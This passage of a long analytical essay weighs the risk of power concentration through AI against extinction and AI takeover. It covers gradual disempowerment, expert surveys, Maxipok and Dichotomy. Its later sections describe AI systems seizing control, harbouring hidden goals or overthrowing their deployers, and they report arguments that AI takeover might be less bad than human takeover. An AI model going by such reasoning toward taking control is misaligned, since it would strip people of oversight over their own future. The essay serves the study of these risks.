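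| Gradual disempowerment | No | A few owners, or AI systems and no humans at all |

Gradual accounts may underestimate how much people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. He also points out that people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing their jobs could lead people to restrict AI long before it could replace them. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that very advanced AI is approaching.

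The objection makes a steady loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. When AI has replaced a tenth of workers, the rest can still hold an effective strike, but many of them may not see a need for one. By the time AI has replaced nine tenths and the need is obvious, a strike would achieve little.

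### Evidence from 2026

Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). Not all of that is for AI, but even if it were, it would be less than 0.2% of the $400 trillion of physical capital in Forethought's example. The spending shows that AI development is concentrated, but four competing companies are still far from controlling the world economy.

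Companies also restrict access to some of the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get full use of those capabilities. Restricting access protects the public from criminals, but it also gives a few people tools that nobody else has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties. For capabilities that are too dangerous to release, Hadshar suggests the compromise of sharing them with several trusted groups, such as Congress and independent auditors.

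The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Even if that 26% had taken up 26% of the company's research time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming the rest of the work took as long as before. If the share were 90%, the same calculation would make research ten times as fast. So the current share matters less than whether it keeps rising.

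Other evidence suggests that AI research can't yet sustain itself without people. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, but more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security, September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

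Overall progress has also been fairly steady. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. A strong feedback loop should eventually make the score rise faster, but most of the increase in Claude's share of research is too recent to have affected the score much.

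No company has kept a clear lead for long. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points in Artificial Analysis's ranking of AI models, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead with 58. Open models, which anyone can download and run for free, were not far behind, so the leading company had an advantage but not a monopoly. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, according to *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026).

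Public rankings can miss the most important gap between AI companies, because companies may have better models that they haven't released. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one such model (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, October 2026). A short lag between public models also gives less protection against the concentration of power when progress is fast. If capabilities improved as much in a month as they now do in a year, a three-month lag would be as large a gap in capabilities as a three-year lag is now.

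This evidence suggests that a few companies dominate AI development, but no single company does. That could change quickly if one company made AI research self-sustaining well before the rest.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

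Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something like democracy or privacy on the scale of a whole civilisation. They did this once for a future in which organisations and governments take no new measures against the risks of AI, and once for a future with practical, cost-effective measures:

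| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks for average severity. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. They also expected practical measures to help less with power centralisation, where the estimate fell by about two fifths, than with the competitive race between developers, where it fell by more than half. One expert thought this was because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

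Saeri and colleagues defined this risk as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to unfair distribution and more inequality. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a dictatorship. An AI monopoly that cost the public $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, even if a court broke it up a year later. The five-year limit also means the study can't show whether any concentration of power would last.

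The 18% estimate has a confidence interval of 12% to 25%, which covers only variation among the experts, not the possibility that they share a bias. They specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime because there are no past cases to use as a guide. The study is better evidence that many specialists take the risk seriously than that its probability is 18%.

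### From concentrated power to lasting power

A group that takes over a government, or a company that becomes extremely rich, could still lose its power within a few years. To keep that power for longer, either one would have to prevent the things that usually bring rulers down.

A general strike or a mutiny could bring down a regime until it had automated the army and police as well as the economy. Once it had, it would face the same problems as any AI-run institution, such as keeping its AI systems loyal after its current leaders died. It would also need protection from foreign rivals, since controlling one country, even the most powerful, would not give it control over every important decision in the world.

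An economic lead could disappear too. If a country produces 90% of the world's output because its technology is far ahead, its share will fall once it has invented nearly everything there is to invent and others catch up. Forethought argues that the country could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took 90% of the solar system's resources would stay dominant even after everyone else had the same technology. Other states would have a strong reason to stop it before it had claimed that much.

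The winners might also turn on one another. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on until only a few were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, which would help keep power dispersed. But if the 51 could use AI to make binding promises never to split, they could safely exclude the other 49 for good.

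Gradual disempowerment might last without anyone taking these steps. There would be no ruler to overthrow or secret plan to expose. To reverse it, people would have to take back control of companies, armies and governments that no longer depended on them, with little bargaining power left.

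## Whether avoiding existential catastrophe is all that matters

Someone whose only long-term aim was to prevent existential catastrophes would have no reason to oppose a permanent oligarchy that made every later century 5% worse.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people acting for the impartial good should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". In *Astronomical Waste* he put the point more strongly, writing that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk. But in a talk transcribed in *effective altruism*, he called Maxipok "at best, a rule of thumb" and said it wasn't meant to hold in every situation.

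### Existential impact and trajectory impact

A measure can improve the long-term future by making an existential catastrophe less likely, or by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. MacAskill and Assadi separate these effects in *Beyond Existential Risk*. P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The letter x stands for the action under consideration, and b for a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. If a catastrophe is worth 0, then

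change in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the part after it is the action's trajectory impact.

In their main example, there is a 1% risk that terrorists will use bioweapons to kill everyone within the century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

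| Choice | Chance of avoiding extinction | Value if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The existential impact of the world government is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so the net effect is a loss of 0.04. Someone following Maxipok would support the world government anyway, because it makes extinction less likely and a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to be a catastrophe.

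The result depends on the numbers assumed. The world government would be the better choice if the risk of extinction were above 5%, or if the harm were temporary. For example, if authoritarian control lasted for only the first tenth of civilisation's future, the loss would be about 0.005, half the gain from the lower risk of extinction.

One counterexample can't refute a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi argue against the more precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

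Here is a case, with invented numbers, where the precise claim would be false. A government starts with a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and can afford only one of two projects:

| Project | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences that raise the chance to 92% | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| A power-sharing treaty that raises the chance to 90.1% and makes the future 3% better | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.028 |

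The treaty does the most good overall, but it has only a twentieth of the existential impact of the pandemic defences.

### Why Dichotomy would support Maxipok

Examples like these depend on some futures being somewhat better or worse than others. According to Dichotomy, almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best, and nothing people do can produce many in between. If so, K would be almost the same whatever anyone did, and the only way to do much good would be to raise P.

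Bostrom made a similar suggestion in 2013, in a reply to Beckstead. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and accepted that it would be less useful if they vary continuously from bad to good.

The argument works only if the futures within each of the two groups are very close in value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If every surviving future scored between 90% and 100%, the futures would look dichotomous, but the world-government example would still work, because a certain loss of 5% is worse than a 1% chance of losing everything. MacAskill and Assadi therefore add two assumptions: people can meaningfully change the chance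 of catastrophe, and differences within each group are very small compared with the gap between the groups. They don't dispute either assumption, and direct their criticism at Dichotomy.

Dichotomy seems implausible at first, because an immortal dictator with a perfectly stable regime could make the world wonderful, terrible or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. There are three ways to defend Dichotomy.

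### Whether survivors would converge

Bostrom mentioned to Beckstead that civilisations that survive and are reasonably good might tend to keep improving until they are close to the best they could be. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, where a passing object either escapes a planet or falls towards it. On their reading of Bostrom, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%.

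The dictator is a problem for this view too, because a ruler can forbid or ignore moral reflection. A civilisation without a dictator could also get stuck if its people followed a mistaken ideology or couldn't undo decisions made by earlier generations.

Wealth is a better reason to expect convergence. People can satisfy most of their selfish wants fairly cheaply, whereas someone who wants to help others can always use more money. Imagine a woman whose utility is 1,000,000 × ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is the number of dollars she spends on herself and *y* the number she spends on doing good. An extra dollar spent on herself adds about 1,000,000/*x* to her utility and a dollar spent on doing good adds 1, so she would spend her first million on herself and give away the rest. She would give away nothing if she had $500,000, but $999 million if she had $1 billion. If everyone became that rich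 after AGI, nearly all resources could end up going towards doing good, even if people only weakly wanted to do good.

But this only shows that the money would go to whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, and some of those are selfish. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. If many people each wanted to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth would satisfy them all. Others might have mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to their god.

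Today's billionaires don't seem to behave like the woman in the example. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about people who own whole star systems, but it doesn't suggest that great wealth alone makes people generous.

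Forethought argues that nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what they are for. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter, and someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want would both support a vaccine. But their aims could diverge much more as they became able to pursue them further. If they could design new minds, the hedonist might fill space with beings in a state of constant bliss who had hardly any desires, and the other person might think this was a terrible waste.

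Better reasoning might not lead people to agree about morality. If there are objective moral facts, Forethought expects most people to find the true moral view strange, even alien, and so have little desire to act on it. If there are no such facts, people with different intuitions have no obvious reason to reach exactly the same answers. Even two utilitarians who agreed to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently.

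In an online discussion of the case against Maxipok, one critic gave a reason to expect more agreement. Some people want to do whatever is good, not just what they currently think is good. If they are unsure what that is and share all their evidence, their views about which moral theories are likely to be true should converge. They might then create similar futures, whether or not those futures were the best. The argument is reasonable for people with this motive, but Forethought doubts that many have it. Most people who care about helping chickens, for example, would not switch to another cause just because a superintelligent adviser said they would eventually change their minds.

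### Whether value has an upper bound

Dichotomy could also be true if it is easy to get close to the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives in peace, with almost no suffering among animals. They don't think any future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Perhaps there is a limit to how good a future can be, and common-sense utopia is near it.

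One way to model this is to add up everyone's wellbeing and put the total through a function that levels off, such as tanh, which never rises above 1. If common-sense utopia has a total of 2, its value is tanh(2), or about 0.96. A civilisation with ten times as much wellbeing would be less than 4% better. If most surviving civilisations had totals of 2 or more, most of them would be near-best.

The limit has to be at about the right height. If it were far above common-sense utopia, many pleasant futures would miss most of the possible value. If it were too low, the world might already be close to it, and saving humanity would add very little value.

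The scope of the limit also matters. If it applies to the whole universe, the number of happy aliens affects what people should do today, and Beckstead's asteroid example counts against that. Such a limit probably wouldn't support Dichotomy anyway, because the universe may be so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. A small enough section of any smooth curve is almost straight, so twice as much wellbeing would be worth almost exactly twice as much, and humanity would never reach the part of the curve that levels off.

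Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that limits the value of the difference humanity makes. The result depends on how the view counts bad things. For example, a civilisation might have a million units of resources and use 999,999 to create happiness and one to create suffering. If the view subtracts the suffering from the happiness and then applies tanh, a function that levels off at 1, the future is worth almost exactly 1. If it applies tanh to each separately, the happiness is worth almost 1 and the suffering subtracts tanh(1), or 0.76, leaving 0.24. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate calculation more natural. It makes a near-best future very hard to reach, because using even a tiny share of resources to create suffering would rule one out.

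There may be no limit to how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, even if a utopia with ten times as many people isn't ten times as good. There are about 10²² star systems within humanity's reach. If a utopia in one solar system could be nearly as good as any future can be, and someone could fill all the other systems with suffering, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of that worst future would then make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who believed this might conclude that preventing extinction was a mistake, which is the opposite of Maxipok.

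A critic replied that beings with miserable lives could choose to end them, so huge numbers of such lives are unlikely unless somebody creates them deliberately, as a threat. This makes a universe full of suffering less likely, but the reduction would have to be enormous to bring the chance below 1 in 10²².

These problems don't rule out every view on which a near-best future is easy to reach. One participant in a *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear but "not totally doomed".

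### Whether the best is vastly better than the rest

Dichotomy could be true for almost the opposite reason. Suppose there is a best way to use resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium". For a hedonist, this might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium were thousands of times better than nearly anything else a civilisation was likely to make, a future full of it would be enormously good, and almost any other future would be close to worthless by comparison.

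The claim has to be about the things future people are likely to create. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't tell us what people will make. Most arrangements of metal aren't cars, but General Motors still makes cars. Stated precisely, the claim is that likely uses of resources that do some good, but fall well short of the best, are on average worth less than a thousandth as much as the best uses.

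Some of the evidence comes from reports of very intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy he found in love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too. Both could be true, since two ice creams may be only slightly better than one while holding your newborn child is far better than either.

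MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment. You can have either ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. They think the first option is either better or at least not clearly worse. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who chooses the first option is treating the best possible experience as less than 1,200 times as good as the best they have known.

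Human choices may be a poor guide here, since people can't imagine experiences their brains can't have. There was also little evolutionary pressure for joy to be as intense as pain, because an animal can die within minutes, but nothing that happens in a few minutes can improve its reproductive prospects as much as death harms them. A designed mind might be capable of far greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than most.

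Great futures could be very rare without futures being dichotomous. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one serious flaw can remove most of the value. In their simple model, each factor is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, a future in the top quarter is worth at least 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

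The model gives a large cluster of futures near zero but no second cluster near the top. A second cluster would exist only if a fair number of civilisations deliberately aimed at the best outcome and succeeded. Smaller improvements could also be valuable. Raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.6 would make any future in the model 20% better.

### Divided resources

All three defences are weaker if different groups control different parts of the future. Suppose people who want to make valorium end up with 30% of the star systems, and the other owners produce almost nothing of value. The future is then worth 30% of the best possible, which falls in neither of the two clusters. If those people had slightly more influence when settlement began, they might get 31%. That change is too small to count as preventing a catastrophe, but it is worth about as much as cutting the risk of one by three percentage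 points. The same could happen if one person used some of her star systems to make valorium and kept the others for herself.

A critic objected that if there were enough groups, Dichotomy might return. With many groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and nearly all surviving futures would have about the same value. For instance, suppose that each group has an equal share of resources and an independent 30% chance of wanting valorium:

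| Number of groups | Average share used for valorium | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46 percentage points |
| 10 | 30% | 14 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 1 million | 30% | 0.05 percentage points |

With a million groups, the future would almost certainly be worth either nothing, if humanity died out first, or about 30% as much as the best future. The critic concluded that surviving until the division would be the priority, because nobody could do much to change the average of so many groups.

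This works only if the groups are independent. If they had all used the same AI advisers, or come from a country with the same laws, one early decision could affect every group. If that decision raised each group's chance of wanting valorium from 30% to 31%, the average would also rise to 31%, however many groups there were. Having many groups therefore evens out luck but not the effects of a shared past, and settlers who all left one planet within a few decades would probably have a lot in common.

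Trade gives defenders of Dichotomy a better reply. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers whether people with good values could get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority wants to maximize total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Both groups would think the result was nearly perfect.

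Some disagreements don't allow such a good deal. If two groups both wanted every galaxy, for incompatible purposes, an equal split would give each only half of what it wanted. Forethought thinks trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if the target is narrow, but only under the right conditions. Whether those conditions hold may depend on who has power when people make the deals.

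### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Nobody knows whether civilisations would converge, whether value has a limit or how much better the best things are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty usually counts against Dichotomy. If you give a 60% chance to Dichotomy and a 40% chance to surviving futures being spread evenly between worthless and perfect, you should put a 32% chance on a surviving future falling between 10% and 90% of the best, so your overall view isn't dichotomous even though you find Dichotomy the most likely theory.

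In the world-government example, the world government is worth having only if the chance of Dichotomy is above 80%. This assumes that the 5% loss never happens if Dichotomy is true, so the world government gains 0.01 in that case. If Dichotomy is false, it loses 0.04. With a 60% chance of Dichotomy, its expected effect is 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.04 = −0.01.

This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be far better in a world where it is true, even a small chance of it might dominate the decision. It is hard to see why a limit on value would make the best futures better. The existence of valorium more plausibly would, because it might make them thousands of times better.

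MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning leads to fanaticism. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the best use of resources is 10 times better than most others, a 9% chance that it is 1,000 times better, and a 0.9% chance that it is 100,000 times better. Multiplying each chance by the size of the benefit gives 9, 90 and 900. The least likely theory contributes most to the total, and if the series continued, a still less likely theory would contribute even more. They also point out that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. This is a good reason not to rely on the high-stakes argument, though it doesn't show that the stakes are equal.

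Someone could also reject Dichotomy and keep Maxipok by arguing that only catastrophes have lasting effects, but this argument repeats the washing-out objection.

### Maxipok as a heuristic

The same discussion produced a different kind of defence, which treated Maxipok as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can't be true or false, so it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with the other rules people might use. A critic who roughly accepted the case against the precise version could therefore still think Maxipok was useful.

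The difference matters because the precise version is false if some excellent action does little to prevent catastrophe, even if nobody knows how to find that action. Suppose a foundation can reliably do 8 units of good by funding catastrophe prevention. It could instead try to improve lasting institutions, where a success would do 20 units of good but a mistake would do 10 units of harm. If it succeeds half the time, it does 5 units of good on average. The foundation therefore does better on average by following Maxipok, even though the best single project is an institutional reform.

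Bostrom worried that a more accurate replacement for Maxipok would be useless. Philosophers could keep weakening the principle until it became "do what is best", which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. MacAskill and Assadi propose something more specific, that people should work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But a foundation that can't tell whether a reform would make the future better or worse also can't tell whether the reform would meet that threshold.

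Maxipok has practical problems too. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objected that people don't know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing down AI might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might let a less careful developer get ahead. Anyone who rejects trajectory changes because their effects are too hard to predict has to explain why the effects of AI policy are easier to predict.

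Maxipok has the advantage of being easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, since none of them would have to accept another's idea of a good society. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. But the world-government example shows that this advantage has limits, because countries that all want to prevent extinction could still disagree about whether a world government is an acceptable way to do it.

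### Lock-ins that are themselves catastrophes

Maxipok would also be a better guide than the world-government example suggests if most bad lock-ins did far more than 5% damage. One critic proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most things that people could lock in with predictable bad effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Bostrom had made a related point to Beckstead, that being stuck forever in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok gives a reason to prevent that as well as extinction.

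Part of the dispute is a matter of definition. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, but that the future would then be, on average, less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Every surviving future might be about 10% as good as the best, or 95% of them might be 5% as good and the other 5% near-best.

In the second case, Bostrom could reasonably call each of the 5% futures a drastic loss of potential. With an 80% chance of survival, the chance of an existential catastrophe would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 96%, instead of 20%. Someone following Maxipok would have a strong reason to work on values and institutions, much as MacAskill recommends. But the weaker Dichotomy doesn't help in a case like the world government, where everyone agrees the loss would be permanent but only 5%.

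### How much room there is for improvement

The choice between Maxipok and a broader aim also depends on how good surviving futures would be anyway. MacAskill compares what we would gain by making survival certain with what we would gain by making every surviving future as good as the best. With an 80% chance of survival, the results, as a share of the best feasible future, are:

| Average value of surviving futures | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making surviving futures the best |
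|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 72% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% | 8% |

The 10% row uses MacAskill's illustrative figures, and there the gain from better futures is 36 times the gain from survival. Someone who expects survivors to converge on a near-best society would accept roughly the 90% row, where survival offers the larger gain. According to Forethought, MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering the arguments about convergence and trade, he now puts it at 5–10%, which is still too low to reverse the result.

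A future with a low percentage can still be good. Our own world with all the suffering removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible future, yet most people would be delighted to live in it. The rows near the bottom of the table fit the view that such a world is already most of what we could hope for.

The table also shows only the gain from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill admits that it is less clear how to make surviving futures better than how to help humanity survive. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he isn't confident that improving the future is the higher priority. On his figures, improving the future should come first if the share of that problem that a given amount of money would solve is more than 1/36 of the share of the survival problem it would solve. At 50%, it would have to be at least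 a quarter.

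## How power concentration compares with extinction and AI takeover

Stopping a small group from taking permanent control is one way to improve futures in which humanity survives. If the group's rule would be terrible enough, doing so also prevents an existential catastrophe. People who disagree about whether power concentration is a distinct risk may therefore be disagreeing about whether the definitions of the risks overlap, whether the risks have the same causes, whether their outcomes differ in value, or whether a policy against one makes another worse.

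### Whether the definitions overlap

Extinction, AI takeover and power concentration are about who is alive or in charge. Existential catastrophe is about how much of the future's potential is lost, so it includes some cases of each and leaves out others:

| Case | Type of risk | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone, and no other civilisation ever replaces them | Extinction | Yes |
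| AI systems take control and build a civilisation of almost no value | AI takeover | Yes |
| A dictator rules forever through loyal AI and ruins nearly everything of value | Power concentration | Yes |
| A few people seize power with AI systems, which then overthrow them and build a worthless civilisation | Power concentration, then AI takeover | Yes |
| A permanent oligarchy makes every century 5% worse | Power concentration | No |
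| A junta rules for ten years and leaves no lasting effects | Power concentration | No |

Permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. Someone who worried only about existential catastrophe would ignore just the last two rows of the table.

AI takeover isn't a catastrophe by definition either. Bostrom's definition is about intelligent life from Earth, so if AI systems took over and built a wonderful civilisation, humanity would have lost control without any obvious loss of potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a more human-centred category, permanent human disempowerment, which it separates from extinction and irreversible collapse. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it loses all meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way to get it back, even if people stay alive and prosperous.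 It isn't clear whether a dictatorship would qualify, since a few people might keep all the influence that everyone else had lost.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the rest. People who delegate important decisions to AI may still be able to take them back, replace the system or change the rules. Concentrated power may also be reversible. A company might run half the economy under a parliament that could still break it up. Anyone who calls this a catastrophe needs separate evidence that the company's power would last and that its owners would use it badly.

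### Whether the causes are the same

Human takeover and AI takeover have much in common. Both become easier once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, and once one developer is far ahead of the rest. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI takeover as the world's most pressing problem, gives this overlap as a reason to worry about power concentration too. An auditor who found a hidden goal in a military AI system might not be able to tell whether it arose by accident in training or an engineer put it there.

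AI takeover differs from human takeover mainly in that it requires AI systems to pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A human takeover can begin with a system that works exactly as its user wants, so progress in alignment can reduce the risk of AI takeover while increasing the risk of human takeover.

Suppose, using invented figures, that alignment has an 80% chance of succeeding. If it fails, AI takeover has a 30% chance and human takeover only 2%, because plotters can't trust their own AI. If it succeeds, AI takeover has no chance and human takeover has a 10% chance. The overall risks are then 6% for AI takeover and 8.4% for human takeover. Research that raised the chance of alignment to 90% would halve the first risk to 3% and raise the second to 9.2%. On these figures, the research would still be well worth doing, since the combined risk would fall from 14.4% to 12.2%, but human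 takeover would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

Some routes don't fit either description. Kulveit and colleagues describe one in which people lose influence as AI replaces their labour and judgement, without any abrupt takeover.

Extinction shares fewer causes with power concentration than AI takeover does. An engineered pandemic, for example, could kill everyone without anybody gaining power. The main link between the two is conflict, since leaders who expect the winner to rule forever have more reason to risk a war. 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to bring the world under one power might be violent, even if the resulting world would be peaceful.

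### What would replace humanity

If humans went extinct, another civilisation would probably replace us, on MacAskill's guesses in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He gives another species a better than 50% chance of rebuilding civilisation if most other mammals survived, and aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe if no other mammals did. This weakens the usual reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad, which is that it leaves nothing behind. Preventing extinction would mainly change which civilisation occupies our part of the universe, and only partly whether any does.

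If both chances are exactly 50%, the probability that somebody replaces humanity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If the replacements would be as good as humans in expectation, extinction costs only a quarter of the long-run value it would cost in an empty universe. That agrees with the 75% discount MacAskill gives as an illustration. The result changes if other species are less likely to rebuild, or if the replacements would be better or worse than us:

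| Chance that another species rebuilds | Chance of any replacement | Loss if replacements are half as good | Loss if equally good | Loss if twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 73% | 45% | A 10% gain |
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 25% | A 50% gain |
| 80% | 90% | 55% | 10% | An 80% gain |

The losses are shares of what a human future would be worth, and they assume that surviving humans would keep the aliens out. They leave out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which would be terrible whoever came later. The last column shows why MacAskill says that people who want to prevent extinction must believe that the alternatives wouldn't be much better than human civilisation. It isn't enough to believe that a human future would be good.

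The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more doubtful about replacement. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, he found it plausible that evolution rarely produces the kind of culture in which each generation builds on the technology of the last. If so, even a pandemic that killed every human but harmed no other animals would probably end intelligent life from Earth. Humans are the only example of such a culture, so there is little evidence either way. Lowering the chance of re-evolution from 50% to 10% reduces the discount from 75% to 55%, which is still large because of the aliens.

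### Why AI takeover is a comparison between civilisations

AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so how bad AI takeover would be in the long run depends on how that civilisation compares with the one humans would have built. Someone who thinks it's impossible to make that comparison could still object to killing or subjugating the people alive now.

Putting the risks on one scale leads to some surprising rankings. Suppose a human future has a value of 100 and extinction reduces that to 75, as in the case where replacements are equally good. AI takeover is then worse than extinction in the long run if the AI civilisation's value is below 75, since that civilisation would probably keep any replacements away. The same is true of a permanent dictatorship, so someone who valued a dictator's future at 50 would have to rank it below a pandemic that killed everyone.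 One could avoid this conclusion by giving aliens a lower value, but that is also a judgement about which civilisations are better.

MacAskill accepts that even very different human societies might have more in common with one another than with anything AI would create, but he thinks human-directed futures would still vary dramatically in value. If the average human future were worth 50, a typical AI future 20, and individual human regimes anything from 10 to 90, the choice between two human regimes could matter more than the choice between humans and AI.

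### Rule by a few humans or by AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he describes his note as rough and isn't confident in its conclusions.

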